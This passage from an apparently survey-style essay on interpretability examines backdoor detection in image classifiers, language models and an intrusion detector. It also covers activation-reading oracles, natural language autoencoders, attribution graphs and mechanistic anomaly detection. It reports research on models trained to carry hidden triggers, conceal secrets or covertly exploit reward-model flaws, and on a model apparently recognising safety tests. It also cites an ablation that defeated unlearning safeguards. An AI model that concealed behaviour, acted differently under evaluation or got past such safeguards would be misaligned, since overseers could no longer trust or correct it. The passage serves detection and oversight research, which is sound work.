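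### What a positive label is worth

Suppose a detector correctly flags 99 per cent of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, and one network in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 networks, 100 are backdoored and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged network has a backdoor is therefore

$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

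A positive label multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 99, from 1:999 to about 1:10. That is a lot of information, but most flagged networks are still clean. A negative label is also useful because it lowers the risk to about 1 in 99,000.

If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the network, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent, provided the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably be related, because two classifiers trained on the same practice networks are likely to use the same cues and misjudge the same clean networks. A different type of evidence, such as a trigger that demonstrably works, would be much more convincing.

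The calculation also depends on the error rates, which hold only for networks like those used to measure them. If a new trigger reduces the detector to flagging 1 per cent of backdoored networks and 1 per cent of clean ones, a positive label does not change the odds that a network has a backdoor, though it reads the same as one from a working detector.

This calculation does not include what causes the behaviour. A detector that used only the supplier's name would justify the same 9 per cent if it had the same error rates. To explain the backdoor, an investigator would have to find the weights responsible, recover the trigger, and show that changing those weights removes the behaviour.

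### Finding the weights responsible

Reese and colleagues describe a test that gives part of a mechanistic explanation. It is designed to detect backdoors that make an image classifier assign any picture with the trigger to one target class. In most common architectures, the inputs to the last layer are never negative, so training makes the target class win for almost any picture with the trigger by giving that class unusually large positive weights. The test adds up the last-layer weights for each class and checks whether one total is an outlier.

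Unlike a sorted-weight classifier, the test outputs a suspected target class and comes with a reason to expect the outlier if the backdoor exists. But it doesn't recover the trigger or show how the earlier layers recognise it.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the traces of a backdoor in language models that someone has fine-tuned from a published base model. For certain weight matrices in each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the difference:

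$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much fine-tuning changed what the matrix writes in that direction. They keep the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two matrices per layer. They record how closely the model's activations align with each direction on ordinary text, then flag any later input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

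The method takes its directions from the weights but uses them to flag individual inputs, not to determine whether the model as a whole has a backdoor. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it flagged between 56 and 100 per cent of completions that involved a trigger and wrongly flagged at most 1.04 per cent of ordinary inputs. In one model, a single direction from an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

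Zhong and Raghunathan also intervene on models by removing the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. They tested this on models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In one model, the intervention restored 76.92 per cent of the original performance on a test of hazardous biology. In another, combined with a short addition to the prompt, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6 to 82.08 per cent. These results are good evidence that such directions can control what fine-tuning introduced, but the figures for backdoors cover only flagging, not intervention.

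A feature that reliably indicates a backdoor may have no part in causing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that makes language models continue English text in French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, it found features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features didn't control the change of language, but removing others from the residual stream suppressed it, and certain features could cause it without the trigger.

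The weight-difference method also has practical limits. It requires the base model, and an attacker who knows about the method could reorder the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions to make the weight difference meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the defender could notice this from the size of the difference. When they audit a model with this method, they can find a backdoor only if its trigger happens to occur in the text they run through the model.

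### Removing a backdoor from an intrusion detector

The most complete case comes from a much smaller network. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 10,500 weights to classify records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. In their first experiment, the trigger set one of the 121 input features, the highest "time-to-live" in the record, to 66. Time-to-live is a counter attached to each packet of data, and its highest value in the original records was always between 62 and 64. They planted the trigger in 1 per cent of the records and labelled the malicious ones among these as benign.

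Their method relies on a property of networks that replace negative numbers with zero. For any one input, each neuron is either on or off. The neurons that are on form the "active paths" from input to output, and along these paths the network only multiplies and adds. Its score for record $i$ is then a weighted sum of the features, apart from a constant, and the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\, x_{ij},$$

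where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is the combined effect of the active paths that start from it.

Høyheim and colleagues computed these contributions for records that the network had called benign, and grouped records with similar contributions. One group contained 3,233 records, all with a time-to-live value of 66. Time-to-live distinguished this group from the rest more than any other feature, which is suspicious because analysts don't normally consider it important for recognising attacks. The researchers then took the paths commonly used by the group and set the weights on them from this feature to the first hidden layer to zero. In a second experiment, the trigger combined two features.

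| Malicious traffic correctly identified | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature trigger, trigger present | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| One-feature trigger, trigger absent | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Two-feature trigger, trigger present | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Two-feature trigger, trigger absent | 90.91% | 90.91% |

This is much closer to a mechanistic explanation than a label is. It identifies the trigger and where it enters the network, and the intervention confirms that those weights mattered. But it explains little of what the later layers do with the signal, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone who requires the complete path from input to output.

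It was also an easy case, because the method needs data in which the trigger is reasonably common, and someone with that data might have noticed the value 66 without analysing the network. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, in one dataset. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or an accidental correlation, so an analyst who knows the subject has to decide which it is.

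### Triggers that are hard to recover

An investigator usually has no examples of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore aims to extract triggers from a language model without assuming anything about them or the behaviour they cause. Its scanner samples text from the model without a prompt. This text may contain the trigger if the model has memorised some of the poisoned training data.

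*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a model whose backdoor is triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. A tone is harder to recover than a fixed phrase, so this result doesn't show that the scanner fails on simpler triggers, although an attacker can choose a tone as the trigger.

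Triggers can also be hard to recover when nobody has tried to hide them. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained small MLPs to give a high score to 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and a low score to every other string. They then tried to recover the secrets, mostly with methods that start from some string and keep changing it to raise the score.

When the other training strings were random, the best method for each type of network recovered at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets on average. When the training strings included near misses, which differ from a secret in only a few places, the network learned to give low scores all around each secret, so a search could no longer follow steadily rising scores toward it. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the best method then recovered between 0.25 and 4.25 secrets. One of the three-layer networks yielded about 0.5, compared with about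 0.3 expected from random guessing with the same amount of computation.

A meta-model that read the weights helped only a little. For three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, its 16 most likely strings included an average of 1.82 secrets, compared with 1.51 from reading candidate strings directly off the weights. With 1,024 guesses, the meta-model's average rose to 3.28. On another set of three-layer networks, it did worse than a search that started from the weights.

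These experiments tested whether the secrets could be recovered, and a classifier might still detect that a network contains some. But they suggest that finding the trigger after a positive label would be difficult, since the secrets were hard to recover even though the training was ordinary, the networks were tiny, and the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for. As noted earlier, cryptographic theory also sets general limits on detection.

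### Whether a safety decision needs more than detection

A defender of weight classifiers can reply that the classifiers were never meant to explain backdoors. Someone choosing between several similar networks can reject the flagged ones without knowing what is wrong with them. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a trojan without damaging the network's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, so rejecting a network may be safer than repairing it based on a partial explanation.

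They also suggest using weight analysis as a fast first check, then verifying its results with trigger inversion, which is slower. In the example with 100,000 networks, the first check would leave only 1,098 for trigger inversion and would miss one backdoored network. This is a strong argument for using the label, whether or not the label explains anything.

Such a classifier works best when networks are plentiful and cheap to replace. A company that has spent a lot of money on one language model won't discard it because of a 9 per cent chance of a backdoor, and will want to see the trigger before deciding. Training a classifier for that model would also be difficult, because Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 practice networks of the same architecture. That is realistic for cheap modifications of a shared base model, but not for large models trained from scratch.

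The reply also assumes that the label can be trusted for the particular network being tested, and the user can't establish this from the classifier's past accuracy alone. If the classifier relies on a side effect of one way of poisoning networks, an attacker who uses another way will get past it. To know when to distrust the label, somebody has to find out which cues produce it, so the classifier needs explaining even if the network doesn't.

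The usefulness of a classifier's label also depends on the decision it informs. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and attackers may be able to exploit these just like planted ones. The origin of the weakness may not matter to someone who only has to decide whether to deploy a network, but someone deciding whether to trust its supplier needs to know whether the trojan was planted, which the label doesn't show.

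## Verbal answers from models trained to read other models

A weight classifier can't describe what a backdoor does, because it can only output labels its designers chose. If the meta-model is itself a language model, an investigator can ask it questions in English and get sentences back. A sentence can contain far more information than a label, but unlike a program, it can't be run on new inputs.

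### How a language model receives activations

*Meta-Models* used one small language model, Phi-2, to read another, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave Llama a prompt containing examples of some behaviour, such as negative film reviews, and recorded its activations. They then gave Phi-2 a yes-or-no question and several placeholder tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector before its first layer, so the researchers could replace the placeholders' vectors with Llama's activations and let Phi-2 process them like words.

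They trained Phi-2 on questions about sentiment, emotions and languages, then tested whether it could tell if Llama was lying, a question outside that training. Phi-2 was about 75 per cent accurate after training on sentiment alone, but only about 50 per cent after training on all three subjects, which is no better than guessing because half of the correct answers were "yes". These figures are averages of only two runs. The researchers also used the prompt to induce each behaviour, so a correct answer may reflect only traces of the prompt in the activations.

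Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reading models to answer open questions as well. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one it will read. The researchers add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder, after the oracle's second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 50, the formula shrinks $v$ to length 10 before adding it, so activations from any layer are scaled to a suitable size.

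The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- About 600,000 ask for the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.
- About 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- About 64,000 are questions about the target's instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Researchers can produce so many examples because the right answers come from the text. But none of these questions is about how the target model computes anything, so training never directly rewards a correct description of a mechanism.

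### Tests on hidden information

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Twenty of these models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time from activations on a prompt that didn't contain it, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On another model, which had to conceal an instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. The secret-word result is better evidence because the concealed instruction was in the prompt in encoded form.

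The oracle could also read the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had been about, such as risky financial advice. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic but not that the advice was bad.

### Answers that come from the prompt or from the reading model

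A correct answer may reveal nothing about the target model beyond its prompt. The reading model may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer as anyone who saw it would, or it may use facts from its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities on earlier reading models.

They first asked six kinds of factual question, such as what currency a country uses. A trained reading model that received Llama's activations averaged 64 per cent correct. They also trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama averaged 64 per cent whether it received the original text or the reconstructions. These questions therefore can't show whether a reading model detects anything beyond the prompt.

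A better question would be what the five-letter network described earlier returns for "bbaaa". Someone who recovered only that string from the network's activations, and assumed that the network counts letters, would predict "a", but the network returns "b". To answer "b", a reading model would need information about this network as well as the string.

Li and colleagues applied the same idea by teaching target models facts about fictional people and then prompting the models with their names. The table shows how often each method correctly gave a person's country of origin.

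| Facts that the target learned | Ordinary model, text only | Trained reading model, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical of the person's name | 36% | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reading model succeeded only when the name itself suggested the answer. In another test, the researchers taught the invented facts to the reading model but not to the target. The reading model's answers then matched those facts 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question, although a faithful description of the target would have contained none of them.

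Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes, using their own dataset and more varied training. Oracles based on open models were about 14 per cent accurate, compared with about 5 per cent without training, and one based on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent accurate. The oracles had never learned these facts, so the improvement over untrained models is evidence that they extracted something beyond the prompt. Most of their answers were still wrong, which may be partly because of the targets. The targets answered open questions about these people with over 80 per cent accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

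The choice of training questions can also make this shortcut less useful. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it. Replacing the older conversational data with these questions raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

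Bauer and colleagues built an improved oracle in response to complaints by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda that oracles invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong, but it still hallucinates frequently. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight samples agree. On a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but kept an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases. The filter removes unstable guesses but not errors that the oracle repeats because of something it learned in its own training.

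### Describing a change in weights

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, avoided the problem of prompt content by asking every model the same question. Their method is called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Choose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and fine-tune a copy of a base model to refer to it.
2. Repeat this for thousands of topics.
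3. Train one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each modified model answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly when attached to it.
4. Attach the adapter to modified models that played no part in its training.

The modified model therefore describes itself, with the adapter's help. Each model in the main experiment referred to its topic only if the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on another 100, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For one Qwen model, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. It was still at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

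The question contains no clue about the topic, so the information must come from the changed weights. But the topic adapter learned a narrow skill. It scored only 1.25 on reporting the headline behind a set of news stories. A second adapter, trained on that headline task, averaged 4.22 on it and 1.22 on hidden topics.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. They compare this to code that scrambles its input and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value. The code shows that "yes" is a possible output, but finding an input that produces it may be practically impossible. An answer such as "basketball" therefore gives the topic of the hidden behaviour without explaining how the model detects the trigger. It could still help to find the trigger, because many search methods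 require a target behaviour.

### Checking a description by reconstructing the activation

All these reading models need training questions with known answers. A team at Anthropic removed this requirement with natural language autoencoders. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, one copy of the target turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and another turns $z$ back into an activation $R(z)$. Training reduces the average error

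$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

A description that omits too much gives a poor reconstruction. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse.

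However, the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations.

A describing model copied from the target also has the target's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these flaws and hide this. Some descriptions of its activations named the Oxford study, though the texts used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. This was a useful discovery about the model, but the describing copy had the same knowledge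 in its own weights, so the study's name may not have come from the activations.

To test whether the model uses what a description mentions, the researchers edited descriptions, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words, the edit succeeded about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme. This is weak evidence that the model planned its rhyme, since the edit may only have made those words more likely.

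Another test doesn't have this weakness. The system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Editing the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't name a number to output, so the result supports the claim that information about the reward influenced the choice.

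### When a sentence explains

Verbal answers differ in what they explain. A reading model could give several true answers about the five-letter network, such as "the string opens with 'bb'", "the answer will be 'b'" or "a flag for 'bb' overrides the letter count". Only the last describes a mechanism. The other two could still be useful, for example to someone who wants a warning before the network answers.

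Karvonen and colleagues accept that their oracles trade mechanistic understanding for a simple question-and-answer interface. Some supporters of meta-models agree that they are non-mechanistic but value that simplicity, because an investigator can select a few tokens and ask about almost anything, whereas circuit analysis usually takes new work for each question. Supporters also hope that meta-models will improve with more data, as language models have. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence for this. In ten of their twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle with the largest and most varied training set did best.

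Critics reply that an unverified answer moves the problem to a second opaque network. Investigators still don't know why the target behaved as it did, and now they also don't know why the reading model gave that answer. A decompiler is opaque too, but its output is easier to test, because a person has to turn a verbal answer into a prediction first, and a vague answer may not yield one. The critics are right about unverified answers, but their objection is much weaker once somebody has tested the answer independently.

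Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before that word appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers then looked for and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The descriptions provided the hypothesis, but the evidence for it came from the word substitution and the training data.

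The right check depends on the verbal answer. In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus reported the correct result, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's output. A separate method that estimates the influence of internal features supported this account. An interchange intervention would test it more directly. An investigator could run the model on a sum that equals 387 and copy the activations that supposedly hold the result into the original run. If the account is right, the model should then report 387, whatever the tool returns.

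Behaviour on new inputs can show whether other answers are correct. The answer "basketball" implies that some trigger will make a modified model mention basketball, and that other triggers won't make it talk about cookery instead. Someone who has the trigger can check this in minutes, but without it, ordinary replies neither confirm nor refute the answer.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations sometimes included the claim that it was in a safety test when its output did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, and the rate of such descriptions fell or stayed the same in every one. That supports using the rate to compare sets of prompts. A single description could still be a confabulation. To rely on it, an investigator would have to change the supposed belief during that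 run and see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implies.

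## Explaining single outputs, and whether an explanation must do so

The claim that a supposed belief changed one of a model's answers concerns a single run. A decompiled program makes claims about a whole domain of inputs. People who ask for an explanation of a network may have any of three requirements in mind:

- The *single-output requirement*: an explanation must show why this input led to this output.
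- The *domain requirement*: an explanation must hold for every input in a stated domain.
- The *application requirement*: an explanation of the whole network must explain a single output when someone applies it to that input.

The five-letter network shows that explaining a single output is different from explaining the general rule. On "abaaa", one head writes 0.8 (the share of a's), the flag for "bb" stays off, and the network returns "a". This trace is accurate and meets the single-output requirement, but it doesn't include the general rule, so nobody could use it to work out that "bbaaa" gives "b".

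The plain majority count, by contrast, is a general rule that gives the correct output for 31 strings but the wrong one for "bbaaa". Anyone who applies it to that string also gets a plausible reason for the wrong output. The label "backdoored" may be true of the whole network, but it fails the application requirement because it doesn't explain any output.

### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the best-known attempt to trace single outputs of a large language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers first train a substitute for them, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers using a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs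 of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

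Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain particular outputs, so the researchers adapt it to one prompt. They take the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. They also add *error terms*, which are the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it. The adapted copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match isn't evidence that the copy works the same way, because the error terms supply whatever the features missed. *Latent Planning Emerges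 with Scale* (2026), which uses the method, points out that the match holds only for the given input.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. With everything else fixed, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

If the source has an activation of 2 and the weight connecting it to the target is 0.5, the edge has a value of 1. If two other edges contribute 0.3 and −0.2, the target receives 1.1 in total and is active if this exceeds its threshold. If the 0.3 came from an error term, that part of the explanation stops there, because error terms have no inputs and nobody can interpret them.

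The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent. They measure this share with a completeness score, which is higher when more of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens and features still in the graph. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. People then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method grouped them well enough.

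The graph describes the adapted copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as predicted.

### How Haiku finds the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first, and the graph contained both routes. In the second, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

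Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a run on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento".

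The swap alone might show only that California features promote "Sacramento" in any context. Together with the other interventions, it is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step on this prompt. The changes in the output matter most, because the technique guaranteed some of the agreement between features by holding earlier layers at the values that the intervention implies.

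Lindsey and colleagues call such cases "existence proofs" and write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are therefore a selection of successes. Even in these cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the adapted copy and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

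### What the graphs leave out

A graph built with fixed attention patterns can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that an induction head found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. The copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small transformer does include this step, in its `match` line.

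The same gap appears in multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features that mark the text after "(B)", but it did not show why the model chose 1945 over the other dates.

Error terms can also hide most of a computation. In one example, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. This is a serious weakness when investigating attacks, which often use unusual inputs.

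Later work has improved the replacement and extended the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a new type of transcoder, tested on 100 prompts. With the same number of active features, its replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a layer-by-layer design. This score is stricter than completeness because it counts only influence that can be followed all the way from the prompt to the output. At 0.617, well over a third of the influence still came from error terms.

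*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that reads both images and text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator and makes the more basic criticism that a graph can be perfectly consistent with the replacement model and still predict the original model's behaviour wrongly. *DifFRACT* therefore runs its tests by removing features from the original model.

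### Why a circuit may not carry over to other inputs

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but circuit researchers usually want to explain a whole task. They often study the task using a template, a sentence pattern in which some words can be changed. A circuit that works on every sentence from the template can still fail on other examples of the task, because the template may hold constant something that matters.

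Suppose an investigator of the five-letter network uses only the eight strings that begin with "ab". The flag for "bb" is off in all of them, so removing it changes nothing. The investigator ends up with a circuit that averages the letters and picks the more frequent one. This circuit is right on all eight strings but wrong on "bbaaa", so testing it on those eight wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Input length causes a different problem, because each feature node in an attribution graph stands for a feature at a particular position. A graph for five letters therefore has no node for a sixth. The RASP program averages over however many letters there are, so it makes a prediction for six. An experiment would be needed to check whether the network's output matches that prediction.

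As one reason for extracting programs, Huang and colleagues write that circuits usually apply to particular input lengths and templates, and don't directly provide one algorithm for all lengths. They don't present this as an experimental result, and it isn't true of every circuit. The account of induction heads applies to repeated sequences of any length, because it refers to "the token after the last match" and not to position 7. Whether a circuit explanation extends to other inputs depends on whether researchers have described its parts in terms that make sense for those inputs, and then tested them there.

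Attribution graphs are hard to generalise in this way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features tended to become narrower as the transcoder grew. Twelve graphs would show different features performing what looks like the same last step, and a person would have to decide that those features belong together.

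Addition was easier, because the researchers could examine all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Another estimated the answer at about 92, and combining the two results gave 95. The connections between features formed a similar pattern across the other sums.

Looking at the whole domain also let the researchers correct their labels. From ordinary text examples, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Both descriptions apply to 36 + 59, but only the first applies to 32 + 43. So even the labels in a single trace may depend on evidence from other inputs.

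The interventions gave mixed results. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Someone who tried only the first intervention would have been too confident in this account.

### Why single outputs matter

Many practical questions are about a single output. Suppose a bank's network refuses someone a loan. The bank could truthfully say that the network usually weighs income against debt, but that may not explain this refusal, since the network may have reacted to a misspelt address. The general account explains the refusal only if it holds in this case, and someone has to check that it does.

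The same question is harder to answer when investigating accidents, because investigators are looking specifically at unusual outputs. An extracted program that matches a network on nearly all inputs can still miss rare behaviour, so it can summarise the network very well and still be no help in explaining its accidents.

This is a good argument for the single-output requirement when the question is about a single output, but it doesn't show that every explanation must meet the requirement. For example, a researcher who wants to know why transformers can copy long lists isn't asking about a particular list.

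### Asking whether an output arose for the usual reason

A safety monitor may only need to know whether an output arose in the normal way, not exactly how it arose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for this purpose in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't report.) In the training data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras, the model would still predict a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason.

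The proposal is to explain the model's behaviour on a trusted set of inputs, then test whether that explanation also accounts for its behaviour on a new input $x^*$. If $f(x)$ measures some property of the output and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average on the trusted set, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the usual reasons can explain. According to *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the monitor would use the features in the explanation to predict the model's result on $x^*$. If those features aren't enough to predict it, the monitor flags the output.

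For the five-letter network, let the trusted set be every string except "bbaaa", and let $f$ be 1 if the network returns "b" and 0 otherwise. The letter count explains every trusted output, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is 16/31, or about 0.52. On "bbaaa" the network returns "b", which puts $f$ 0.48 above this mean, but the letter count predicts "a", which would put $f$ 0.52 below it. The letter count doesn't explain this output, so the monitor raises an alarm.

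A simpler monitor that checked each activation for unusual values would miss this. The flag for "bb" is on in seven of the trusted strings and the share of a's is 0.6 in nine of them, so only the combination is new.

ARC distinguishes this task from that of the weight classifiers described earlier, which try to decide whether a network contains a backdoor when nobody has seen the trigger. A monitor sees the triggering input and only has to recognise it, which ARC expects to be "radically easier". But the full proposal requires an explanation of normal behaviour, and ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation at the time. It also thought there was a good chance that finding one would be impossible. Experiments so far have used substitutes for these explanations.

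### Tests of anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They gave their detectors trusted examples of easy questions with Alice-like names. The detectors then had to identify the Bob-like cases among harder questions, using names that were not in the trusted set.

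The best detector had an average AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. These detectors could also learn from unlabelled test examples. On Llama, all average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked well on every model and task.

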